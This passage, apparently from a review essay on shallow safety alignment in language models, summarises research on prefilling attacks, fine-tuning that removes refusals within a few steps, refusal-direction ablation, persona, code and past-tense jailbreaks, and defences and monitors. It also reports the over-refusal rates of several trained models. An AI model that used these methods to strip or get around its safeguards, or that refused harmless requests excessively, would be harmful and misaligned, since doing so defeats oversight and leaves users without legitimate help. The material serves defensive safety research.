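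The prefilling results are stronger evidence than the KL profile, because the profile, like Jain and colleagues' comparison of Llama models, reflects ordinary chat training as well as safety training. The effects of chat training may shrink later in the answer for any kind of prompt. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) counted the tokens at each position that a Llama base model favoured more than a chat model did. The count fell at later positions for both kinds of prompt, from about 45 to 35 on harmful ones and from about 30 to 25 on harmless ones.

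### Undoing safety training in six steps

If refusal depends on the first few tokens, a little further training should remove it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions paired with harmful answers. The share of harmful answers on the benchmark rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. At the start of fine-tuning, the loss and its gradient were much larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, and the model's predictions also changed most at those first tokens.

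They then tried to protect the opening. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of the training answer contributes its full gradient. In their modified version, the gradient at position t has a weight

w_t = 2σ(−β_t r_t), with r_t = log[π(y_t) / π₀(y_t)]

Here π₀ is the model before the new fine-tuning, and both probabilities are conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens. At the start of training, r_t is zero and the weight is 1. As training makes the token more likely, the weight falls towards zero at a rate set by the constant β_t. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for all later ones. When a token is about 7.4 times as likely as it was under π₀ (r_t = 2), its weight is 0.04 at the second position but 0.90 at the tenth. Training can therefore change most of the answer freely, but it is much more restricted in changing the first five tokens.

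After fine-tuning on the same 100 harmful examples with this restriction, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. The model could still learn harmless tasks, although it scored 37.4% rather than 41.7% on school maths problems. This is some of the best evidence for the view because it comes from an intervention, in which limiting changes to the first five tokens preserved most refusals. But the tests used ordinary harmful requests, and the model could still learn from the later tokens of the harmful answers, so these results don't suggest that it would withstand prefilling.

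### Why the later tokens stay as they were

Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the answers that appear in each kind of training. In supervised training, the model imitates answers written by people, and people who decline a request do so from the first sentence. Nobody naturally writes an answer that gives two steps of harmful instructions and then refuses to continue, so the model never sees an example of what to do after a harmful opening.

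Training with a reward has the same gap for a different reason. The reward applies only to answers that the model generates itself, and once the model opens almost every answer to a harmful request with a refusal, those answers rarely begin harmfully. If one sample in 10,000 does, the reward can penalise what follows a harmful opening only in that sample.

DPO is a harder case, because its training pairs contain whole harmful answers. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation that covers both DPO and supervised training. It starts from the tendency of a language model to continue a text as it began, which the paper calls autoregressive consistency.

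If the correct token at some position has probability p, then slightly raising the score behind that probability raises log p at the rate

1 − p

and this sets how hard supervised training pushes at that position. Suppose the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.02. The push there is 0.98. Forty tokens later the refusal is well under way, the next word is almost certain at 0.99, and the push is 0.01. The later tokens of a refusal teach the model little because it already predicts them. DPO also pushes down the probability of harmful answers, but the rate is again 1 − p, so a harmful token that follows almost inevitably from the ones before it gets only a weak push.

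To turn this into a theorem, Lyu and colleagues assume that for any small ε there is a position t_c after which the base model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε. This has to hold for refusals and harmful answers alike. Let A_t be the matrix of derivatives of the model's output probabilities with respect to its scores. The assumption implies that

‖A_t‖² < 2ε for all t > t_c

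where ‖A_t‖² is the sum of the squared entries. If the derivatives of the scores with respect to the weights θ are also bounded, by a constant C, then

‖∇_θ p_t‖ < C√(2ε)

where p_t is the whole set of next-token probabilities at position t. A small change to the weights therefore barely moves the late probabilities, whatever objective produced it. From this, Lyu and colleagues conclude that the early positions dominate the first gradient step of both supervised training and DPO.

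The final theorem extends the argument to many steps of plain gradient descent. It adds three assumptions: the second derivatives of the late probabilities are bounded, the gradient of the loss is bounded throughout, and the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps. The late probabilities then stay within a chosen tolerance of the base model's.

Real models don't come close to satisfying the main assumption. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the average probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then settled at around 0.5, which Lyu and colleagues describe as support for only a "soft" version of the assumption. At ε = 0.5, the bound on ‖A_t‖² is 1. Their proof already shows that ‖A_t‖² is below 1 for any probabilities, so the bound adds no information.

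Later tokens could also matter more in total than the first, because there are so many of them. Three hundred late tokens with a push of 0.01 each would add up to 3 if they all pushed in the same direction, compared with 0.98 from the first token. The result also depends partly on the limit on the learning rate, since a small enough total change in the weights would leave the predictions of any smooth model almost unchanged. The argument still gives a good reason to expect a weaker signal per token later in the answer, but it doesn't prove that real safety training must be shallow.

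Bach and colleagues had already argued in 2025 that the training signal gets weaker later in the answer. They reasoned from the form of the loss, without a formal proof, that early tokens influence every later prediction, while later tokens depend on longer contexts that dilute the gradient. The claim about dilution is doubtful for a transformer, because every token passes through the same number of layers whatever its position.

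Their experiment on Llama 3.1 8B is more informative. The KL divergence between the chat model and its base fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later on. They ran the two models side by side and, at every position, lowered the score of each token that the base model favoured more than the chat model did, in proportion to the difference. The success rate of a four-token prefilling attack dropped from 47.5% to 0.2%. So training had changed the model's predictions at later positions in a useful direction, but too weakly to stop the attack. Jain and colleagues found something similar when they scaled up the weight update after supervised safety training.

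### Training on answers that start badly

The obvious remedy is to supply the missing examples. Qi and colleagues built training texts from a harmful instruction x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and then a refusal r, and trained the model to

minimise −log π(r | x, h₁…h_k)

Half the time k was zero, which gives an ordinary refusal. Otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 such examples, mixed with harmless instructions and the model's original answers to them, to preserve its other behaviour. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

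| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised suffix, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The KL divergence from the base model rose at later tokens, as intended. In a comparison of general answer quality against an older OpenAI model, the win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

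Lyu and colleagues tested whether extra safety training alone could explain the result by further training Llama-2-7B-Chat on the same safety data with plain refusals only. Prefilling attacks of 25 to 100 tokens still succeeded 75.3% to 84.3% of the time. When the refusals in the training data followed harmful openings, the attacks succeeded 3.8% to 20.9% of the time, so the improvement came from the recovery format rather than the additional refusals.

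But the model learns to recover only in situations similar to the one it practised. Lyu and colleagues also inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in an answer that began as a proper refusal. This attack succeeded against the recovery-trained model 18.4% to 34.3% of the time, even though the opening was intact. They then trained a model on such insertions, placing each one at whichever of 32 positions made a harmful continuation most likely. The attack's success rate fell to between 2.7% and 5.9%, while success rates for prefilling stayed about the same as after recovery training. The model therefore has to learn to abandon harmful text wherever it appears, as well as to keep refusing deep into the answer.

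Recovery training also works less well when the harmful opening is long. Zhang and colleagues took long openings from the harmful answers of a GPT model that they had deliberately misaligned. After 500 harmful tokens, a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused in 47% to 61% of cases across four benchmarks, compared with at most 1.3% for the original model. This is a large gain, but the refusals are still far from reliable. The gain was also easy to undo, as fifty steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions cut the recovery-trained model's refusals after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%.

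Bach and colleagues took another route and trained the effect of their side-by-side method into the weights. Prefilling success fell from 90.1% to 14.8% on Llama-3.1-8B and from 96.1% to 16.4% on Qwen-3-8B, but only from 85.9% to 44.3% on Qwen-2.5-7B. (For the untreated Llama-2-7B-Chat, Bach and colleagues report a prefilling success rate of 23.0%, well below the 57.0% above, on different test prompts and openings.)

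### Asking the model again in mid-answer

Any-Depth Alignment, a method by Zhang and colleagues, does not change the model's weights. A chat model's input format uses a few special tokens to mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer starts. During safety training, the model always begins to refuse or comply right after these tokens. Any-Depth Alignment inserts them again at regular intervals while the model is answering, in a side branch that the user never sees.

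In the simpler version, the model writes up to 20 tokens in the side branch. If they contain a refusal, the system stops the main answer and returns the refusal. With 500 harmful tokens already in place, this raised Gemma-2-9B's refusal rate from almost zero to between 79% and 94%, depending on the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 refused more than 95% of the time under the same conditions.

These results fit the shallow view well. The harmful text is still in the context and the weights are the same, but the model refuses once the input looks like the start of an answer. Safety training apparently taught it to refuse at the start of an answer, and it could still do so hundreds of tokens later.

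The other version replaces the side branch's text with a simple classifier applied to the activations at the inserted tokens. It caught at least 99.7% of the harmful openings, which is possible because signs of harm in those activations grow clearer as the answer proceeds. On harmless prompts that contain alarming words, it raised false alarms in 0.4% of cases, compared with 6.2% for the text version. These rates exclude refusals by Gemma-2-9B itself, which refused 14.0% of the same prompts without the added checks.

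Some harmful text can reach the user before a check stops the answer. The method also needs an operator who controls the system, since anyone running an open-weight model can switch the check off.

### Reasoning first, or deciding first

Safety training has more text to act on in models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such models by reinforcement learning with four rewards. A grader model checks whether the reasoning assesses the safety of the request, whether the reasoning and answer are both free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer is useful. After this training, the KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and low on general prompts.

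This is the profile that Qi and colleagues hoped for, but it doesn't establish that the trained model could break off a harmful answer. The trained model writes a safety assessment where the base model would not, so the two should differ at many positions either way. Prefilling the start of a harmful answer would test that ability directly. The three attacks that Sun and colleagues report, an optimised suffix and two methods that rewrite the request, all work through the prompt instead, and they succeeded 2% to 4% of the time.

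The gain also came with many more refusals of harmless prompts. The original model, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, gave safe responses to 53.2% of a set of adversarial prompts and refused 4.7% of harmless ones. After training, it gave safe responses to 98.4% of the adversarial prompts but refused 47.7% of the harmless ones. Adding harmless prompts to the training data reduced these refusals to 22.3%, with safe responses to 95.6% of the adversarial prompts. Part of the improvement must therefore come from the model refusing more prompts of every kind.

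Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw the opposite lesson from the KL profile in *SHALLOWDEFEND*. They argue that if a few tokens determine the course of the whole answer, the developer should put an explicit decision there. Their model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a line saying either comply or refuse, and then its reply. They trained it on conversations in which the attacker spreads a harmful request over several messages. Because they know in advance which conversations are harmful, they can use a simple rule, without a judge, to reward the model for writing the right word on the decision line.

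On five sets of such conversations, the average share of safe replies rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Over-refusal on one benchmark also rose, from 10.0% to 20.4% for Llama and from 7.2% to 26.4% for Qwen. The effect of training, measured as KL divergence from an untrained model with the same instructions, was still concentrated, but in a different place. It was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and faded during the reply.

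Ma and colleagues tested whether the decision controls the reply by overwriting the decision. When they forced it to refuse, even the untrained models gave a safe reply every time, similar to the 2024 finding that a refusal phrase made base models safe. When they forced it to comply, the untrained models became far less safe, but the trained models' safety fell much less. Training had therefore changed the replies as well as the decision. Removing the decision line from training did the most damage of any change they tried. The resulting model was less safe than the original against attacks written by people.

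A concentrated change can evidently be useful if it affects a decision that the model makes before it answers, but it is still shallow in the original sense. When Ma and colleagues forced a refusal and then wrote the beginning of a harmful reply after it, the protection wore off gradually on Llama and quickly on Qwen. The trained Qwen model ended up little better than the untrained one. Ma and colleagues exclude attackers who can write into the model's answer, and because all of their test attacks followed a fixed script, they leave open how well the method would work against attackers who adapt to it. The decision also has to be correct, and the trained Llama model still gave unsafe replies in 41.5% of cases on the attacks written by people.

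### Why does a harmful answer begin?

Most users of a commercial model can write only the prompt, so the model produces the first token of the answer itself. Shallow alignment explains why a harmful answer continues once it has begun, but not why rewording the request, for example in the past tense, makes the model begin one. Safety training has its largest effect on the first few tokens, and that effect fails against a successful wrapper.

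Qi and colleagues measured the KL profile on plain harmful instructions, so it doesn't show how much training changed the first token after a wrapped request. The view explains why an attacker using an optimised suffix needs only an agreeable opening, but not why a particular suffix makes the model produce one.

Recovery training offers an indirect test. A model that has learned to stop partway through harmful answers in general should also stop when a reworded prompt has led it to start one. Gemma-2-9B did not do this. Zhang and colleagues report that AutoDAN, an automated attack that rewrites the prompt in fluent language, succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92% against the original.

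The results for Llama-2 look better but are hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that recovery training made the model more resistant to attacks through the prompt but also increased over-refusal. When Lyu and colleagues trained it on inserted passages, the success rate of optimised suffixes fell from 34.5% to 2.5%. But two attacks that rewrite the request succeeded only 7.5% and 5.5% of the time before this training, so there was little room for improvement. For these attacks, Lyu and colleagues also compared the new model only with the original, not with their control that had extra training on plain refusals, so some of the gain may come from those extra refusals.

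One possible reason for the failure on Gemma is that the recovery examples always contain the harmful request in plain form. The model may have learned to stop only when a harmful opening follows a plain harmful request, and a disguised prompt lacks the plain request. Jain and colleagues' account would predict this, since an update that barely responds to a disguised request at the end of the prompt may respond just as weakly a few tokens later. The two views would then describe successive stages of the same failure, in which the disguise gets the model to start answering and the lack of training at later positions lets it continue. One test would be to give a recovery-trained model the same harmful opening after the plain request and after the disguised one, and compare how often it stops.

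## The view that models recognise harm but fail to refuse

The rank-one example left open the possibility that a model may comply with a disguised request even though its activations still represent the request as harmful. If real jailbreaks work this way, the model already has this information, but safety training has failed to connect it to refusal.

Researchers test the idea by looking for directions in activation space that track harm or refusal, then shifting the activations along those directions to see how the model's answers change.

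### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. At every layer, they recorded the activations at the template tokens, the special tokens between the user's message and the answer. They then took a difference of means:

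r = (mean activation on harmful instructions) − (mean activation on harmless instructions)

Suppose the harmful mean is (3, 1) and the harmless mean is (1, 1). Their difference r is (2, 0), so the means differ only in the first coordinate. Adding r to a harmless activation of (1, 4) gives (3, 4), which matches the harmful mean in the first coordinate. Removing the direction of r sets the first coordinate to zero for every prompt.

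This gives one candidate for each layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that most strongly affected refusal on separate validation prompts while changing the model's other behaviour least.

Without any intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test instructions. They mostly stopped refusing when the direction was removed throughout the model. Adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction had little effect on most other abilities. Llama-3 70B's score on a general knowledge test went from 79.9% to 79.8%, though its score on a test of common misconceptions fell from 61.8% to 59.5%.

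Removing the direction had a less uniform effect on harmful answers. On another benchmark, Qwen 7B gave harmful answers 79.2% of the time after this removal. Llama-2 7B did so 22.6% of the time with its default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and 79.9% of the time without that prompt.

Arditi and colleagues studied how an optimised jailbreak suffix affects activations along the refusal direction, though they tested only one suffix on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. With the suffix attached, the activations of harmful instructions aligned with the refusal direction about as weakly as those of harmless ones. Random suffixes of the same length had no such effect. The attention heads that normally contributed most to the refusal direction drew on the suffix instead of the harmful instruction.

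It is unclear what the direction represents. The harmful instructions in the comparison were also the ones the models refused, so a difference of means cannot separate harm from refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger". *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies the same method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B but sorts the prompts by whether the model refused them. This comes closer to measuring refusal, although the refused prompts are presumably still more harmful on average.

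### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Separating harm from refusal takes prompts on which the two come apart, namely harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected both kinds, all in plain wording. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens. They chose these positions because chat models refuse far less often when the template tokens are missing. (Any-Depth Alignment exploits the same dependence.)

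When the model accepted a harmful request, its activations at the end of the instruction were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, a few tokens later, they were closer to those for harmless requests that it accepted. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. So the activations at the end of the instruction track whether the request is harmful, and those at the end of the prompt track whether the model will refuse it.

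This adds to the doubt about what Jain and colleagues' clusters show. They measured activations at or just after the end of the prompt, but the model may have represented the harm a few tokens earlier.

Zhao and colleagues define the harmfulness direction as the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1, so the two are nearly perpendicular. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone are not enough to distinguish their effects.

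To distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, Zhao and colleagues described a request to the model and asked it to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it couldn't. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", and subtracting it from a harmful request changed "Certainly" to "No". Adding the refusal direction to a harmless request left the answer at "No", so they conclude that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement of harm.

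The evidence about the harmfulness direction is fairly strong, because the same direction produces "Certainly" here and refusals elsewhere, so it doesn't simply favour words of agreement or refusal. The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker, because "No" is itself a word of refusal. In an example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, adding the refusal direction to a harmful request changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", so the answer no longer reliably reflected the model's judgement. A reader of their online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction acts in a shallow way, by directly producing refusal tokens.

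The refusal signal was low overall on jailbreak prompts, but the harmfulness signal remained high for some of them. Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector, which classifies a request by the harmfulness cluster it falls in. On persuasion attacks against Qwen2, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. The harmfulness signal also changed little when they fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests.

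### How three attacks change the two signals

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, extended these measurements from the prompt into the answer, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They computed the two prompt directions at the same positions as Zhao and colleagues, from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. For the answer, they averaged activations over the first 32 tokens of refusals (R), harmful answers (H) and answers to harmless prompts (B). To get the harmful answers, they removed the refusal direction. After scaling to length 1, the two response directions are

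harmfulness: H − B, and refusal: R − H

The refusal direction compares two answers to the same harmful requests, so differences in topic largely cancel.

At layer 12, in the middle of Llama, the two harmfulness directions and the two refusal directions are all similar. By layer 27, the directions within each pair are still similar, but the harmfulness directions are almost at right angles to the refusal directions. Chua and colleagues found the same structure in five model families. They also measured three kinds of successful jailbreak at layer 27.

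| Attack | Harmfulness in prompt | Refusal in prompt | Both signals during answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | High | Low | High |
| Rewriting by another model (PAIR) | Low | High | High |
| Request hidden in code (CodeAttack) | Low | Low | Moderate |

This view fits the persona attack, in which the model represents the harm but the refusal signal is missing. In the code attack, by contrast, the model represents the request at the end of the prompt much as it would a harmless one. The rewriting attack is hard to explain on any view, because the refusal signal is high but the model still complies. A high reading at one late layer therefore can't be sufficient for refusal.

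Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harm while writing the harmful answer, but too late to change the answer. This conclusion warrants caution because they built the response harmfulness direction by comparing harmful text with harmless text, so the direction should give a high reading on any harmful text, whatever its source. They also measured each attack at the answer token where its signal peaked, which favours high readings. The high refusal signal is particularly odd because a successful jailbreak produces a harmful answer, and R − H points away from harmful answers.

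*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) shows how much readings on a harmfulness direction depend on the words in the answer. At the start of a small Qwen model's answer to a harmful request, the reading was normally 2.80. It fell to 0.22 when the answer began with an agreeable prefilled phrase, and to −0.82 when it began with an unrelated phrase introducing a fun fact. Kwon therefore treats these readings only as an illustration. Zhang and colleagues found that a model can refuse hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer, which is better evidence that information about harm is usable late in the answer.

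### Training the two signals to rise together

HARC, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, is also a training method. Let p_h be the cosine between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and p_r the cosine between the activation at the end of the prompt and the refusal direction. On harmful prompts, training minimises

max(0, m − p_h) + max(0, m − p_r)

where m is a target level. With m = 0.5, a prompt with p_h = 0.6 and p_r = 0.1 has a loss of 0 + 0.4, so training raises only the refusal signal. On harmless prompts the loss is max(0, p_h) + max(0, p_r), which pushes both signals down to zero or below. The same terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Another term trains the model to write refusals, and a KL term keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.

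These formulas don't directly link the two signals, so a model could satisfy them by raising each separately. But Chua and colleagues recomputed the directions after training and found them much more closely aligned, both in the trained layers and in later layers. The persona and rewriting attacks had also moved into the region occupied by plain harmful requests.

The table shows the average success rate of four attacks, the success rate of the one that hides requests in code, and the over-refusal rate on harmless prompts that sound alarming, all in per cent. RepBend is an earlier method that reshapes activations along learned safety directions.

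| Training | Llama, all attacks | Llama, code | Llama, over-refusal | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, code | Qwen, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 | 35.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 41.7 | 9.1 |
| Supervised, same data | 15.7 | 45.5 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 50.5 | 33.9 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 15.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 39.7 | 16.5 |
| RepBend | 7.8 | 29.5 | 87.8 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 100.0 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 29.0 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 34.0 | 2.6 |
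| HARC and DPO | 1.5 | 6.0 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 | 5.7 |

DPO and RepBend reduce attack success on Llama more than HARC does. HARC's advantage is that it makes the models more resistant without making them refuse more harmless prompts of this kind. Adding DPO to HARC made Llama much more resistant, but over-refusal on a second benchmark rose to 19.5%, from 7.4% in the original model. The combination made Qwen less resistant than HARC alone did.

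These results support the view only in part. Supervised training on the same data already achieved most of the reduction in attack success. That training lacked HARC's KL term, which keeps the model close to the original on harmless prompts, so the comparison can't separate the term's contribution to HARC's low over-refusal from the coupling's. When Chua and colleagues applied the coupling to the prompt alone or to the answer alone, attack success fell about as much as with both, so the late harm signal was not essential for resisting these attacks. Using both mainly reduced over-refusal.

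Requests hidden in code still looked harmless to the trained models. Chua and colleagues explain that the loss gives almost no training signal when an activation is at right angles to both directions. This explanation seems to be wrong. For an activation a whose cosine with a fixed direction is p, the gradient of that cosine has length

√(1 − p²) / ‖a‖

which is largest at a right angle. Jain and colleagues' account of narrow updates offers a likelier explanation. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama, HARC did reduce the success of code attacks from 68.8% to 24.2%, while three other attacks fell below 1%.

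Chua and colleagues did not test attackers who know how the defence works. Anyone with access to the weights can also undo it by fine-tuning on about 160 harmful examples.

### Directions that respond to the wrapper

Training against jailbreaks can also teach a model to react to the wrapper. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of jailbreaks and harmless prompts. The average harmfulness score of its answers to jailbreaks fell from 0.65 to 0.05. They then looked for the linear map that best predicts each activation after this training from the same activation before it:

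a_after ≈ W a_before + b

If training had changed nothing, W would be the identity matrix I, which leaves every vector unchanged. The singular directions of W − I therefore show which features of the input training acted on, ranked by the size of the change.

The top direction in the later layers predicted refusal well, and removing it at layer 25 stopped the trained model from refusing at all. Several smaller directions responded to the style of an attack. One responded to words such as "fictional" and "hypothetical", and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. A third responded to imagined scenarios combined with a demand for a cheerful opening. PAIR attacks often have this form, and removing the third direction stopped the model from refusing them, but the model still refused the other kinds of attack.

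This is direct evidence that the model refused some jailbreaks partly because it had learned what they look like. Pan and colleagues tested this weakness by having another model reword jailbreaks to avoid the words that contributed most to refusal. With 80 examples of each attack in the training data, the reworded attacks still succeeded 42% of the time, compared with at most 12% for four other types of attack. With 160 examples, the figures were 30% and at most 5%. Claude v1.3's refusal of harmless role-play may be a cruder case of the same reliance on appearance.

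The method can detect only features that training changed. If the model could already represent harm before safety training, as Pan and colleagues think likely for toxic content, that representation may not appear in W − I. Their results are therefore consistent with the view that models recognise harm, but show that refusal can also depend on other features.

Other work also finds more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals for lack of ability or missing information, and found them distinct. Yet adding any of them to the activations produced much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. Wollschläger and colleagues, whose work *Minionese* (2026) summarises, found families of directions that can each control refusal. Arditi and colleagues' finding that one direction is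 enough to switch refusal on or off still holds, but other directions can do so too.

### Does the training objective change the geometry?

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, safety-trained three base models in three ways and compared the resulting refusal directions. The first method was ordinary supervised training, and the second was supervised training on answers that first reason about whether the request is safe. The third was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which, like DPO, learns from pairs of good and bad answers, but does not use a frozen copy of the model.

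Supervised training, ORPO and training with reasoning each moved the refusal direction away from the base model's, and each produced a different direction. In every model, the directions from supervised training and ORPO were closer to each other than to the one from training with reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts peaked in layers 22 to 30 after supervised training and ORPO, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

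The objective seems to affect the geometry, but models with similar geometry were not similarly safe. The table shows the success rate of 2,000 adversarial prompts and the over-refusal rate, both as percentages.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, attacks | Llama, over-refusal | Gemma-2-9B, attacks | Gemma, over-refusal | Qwen3-8B, attacks | Qwen, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.5 | 6.0 | 59.1 | 0.4 | 51.2 | 17.2 |
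| Supervised | 47.8 | 59.6 | 44.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 62.4 |
| With reasoning | 45.3 | 42.8 | 38.6 | 0.8 | 36.6 | 24.0 |
| ORPO | 21.8 | 34.4 | 3.4 | 31.6 | 18.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO's refusal direction is the closest to that of supervised training, yet its models were far more resistant to these attacks. The angle between two refusal directions evidently predicts poorly how well the models generalise.

Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched, but the two supervised methods used 4,000 safety prompts mixed with 16,000 harmless ones, while ORPO, which needs pairs of answers, used a different set of 11,179 prompts. Some of ORPO's advantage may therefore come from the data. The results were also somewhat unstable, since 7% of the harmless prompts switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model. Because Nguyen and colleagues computed a single direction from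 harmful and harmless prompts, they couldn't test whether any objective brings harmfulness and refusal closer together. HARC's before-and-after comparison is more informative here.

### Reading the harm signal and adding it back

Information in a model's activations may not affect its answer. A classifier might identify harmful requests by a pattern that later layers never use. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026), for instance, reports an axis that predicts jailbreak success with an AUROC of about 0.97, but does not claim that the axis plays a causal role.

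Kwon tested the causal question for prefilling attacks, mainly on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. A prefilled opening comes after the prompt, so it cannot change the activations the model computed on the prompt, and the harm signal in them is guaranteed to stay the same. Kwon could still test whether that signal was strong to begin with and whether it influenced refusal.

Results from Qwen2.5-1.5B strongly support the view that models recognise harm but fail to refuse. The model refused every harmful request in its plain form, but only 3% when an agreeable opening was added. The requests it answered still scored 0.975 on a harm classifier, compared with 0.055 for harmless requests. Used as a monitor, the classifier had an AUROC of 1.0 and caught every harmful request with no false alarms on ordinary harmless ones.

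The signal also seems to play some part in refusal. Under a weaker opening, the model refused 41 requests and complied with 29. The harm score predicted which ones it refused with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer. When Kwon added the harm direction to the activations during the answer, refusals of harmful requests rose to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. The model refused 12% of harmless requests.

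But when Kwon added the harm direction at every position, none of the settings tested restored refusal only for harmful requests. With the best setting, the model refused 83% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones. One likely reason is that adding the direction to the prompt makes the rest of the network process a harmless request as harmful. A direction that detects harm very well can therefore still be a poor way to control refusal.

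A different intervention was more selective. Kwon took the average difference between the model's activations when it was refusing and when it was complying under the attack, and added it early in the answer. Refusals rose to 74% on new harmful requests, but only from 12% to 18% on harmless ones. The attacked model seems to have lacked the state that leads to a refusal, which the harm direction alone reproduces poorly.

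The prefilled opening works largely through what Lyu and colleagues call autoregressive consistency, and does not seem to work mainly by suppressing a safety mechanism. Kwon tested a base model, which has no such mechanism, by blocking attention from the early answer tokens to the opening. Harmful content fell from 64% to 25%, but stayed at 64% when Kwon blocked the same amount of attention to other tokens.

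Kwon also withdrew an earlier claim, based on a cosine of about 0.1 between two directions, that refusal depends on a feature separate from harm. The low value came largely from the model refusing harmless prompts that contained alarming words. In a controlled comparison, Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all the harmful prompts, with or without such words, but it also refused 59% of harmless prompts with alarming words and 8% of those without. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence by itself. Zhao and colleagues reported a similar cosine for Llama 2, but they measured at different token positions and also supported the distinction with interventions, so Kwon's retraction does not refute their result.

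The monitor's perfect score also depends on how the requests are worded. On harmful prompts from another benchmark, the classifier's average score was 0.49. Training it on more varied harmful prompts made it more sensitive, but false alarms on harmless prompts with alarming words rose from 12% to 64%. Unlike prefilling, a wrapper also changes the prompt, and with it the activations that the monitor uses. Requests hidden in code would be especially hard for the monitor to catch, since Chua and colleagues found that such requests resemble harmless prompts on both signals before the answer begins.

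## The view that the training data leaves out too many phrasings

If safety fine-tuning fails because its data leaves out too many phrasings, adding the missing ones should solve the problem. This coverage view is the most hopeful of the explanations because the fix would require more data but no new method.

Very ordinary rewording can defeat a refusal, which supports this view. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) generated many natural-sounding questions related to each harmful request. They didn't write the questions as jailbreaks or adjust them to the target model's replies, yet the attack success rate reached 82% on GPT-4 and 93% on GPT-3.5. The questions could contain details that the original request lacked, so they could differ from it in more than wording.

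### A change of tense

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) tested a single change of wording in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* They took 100 harmful requests from ten categories and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each one as a question about the past. They made 20 attempts per request and counted the attack as a success if at least one answer was harmful. GPT-4, Llama-3 70B and a simple rule-based check each scored the answers.

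The table gives attack success rates in per cent. R2D2 is a research model trained against optimised suffixes, and the o1 models were OpenAI's first reasoning models.

| Model | Plain, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, GPT-4 judge | Past tense, Llama judge | Future tense, GPT-4 judge |
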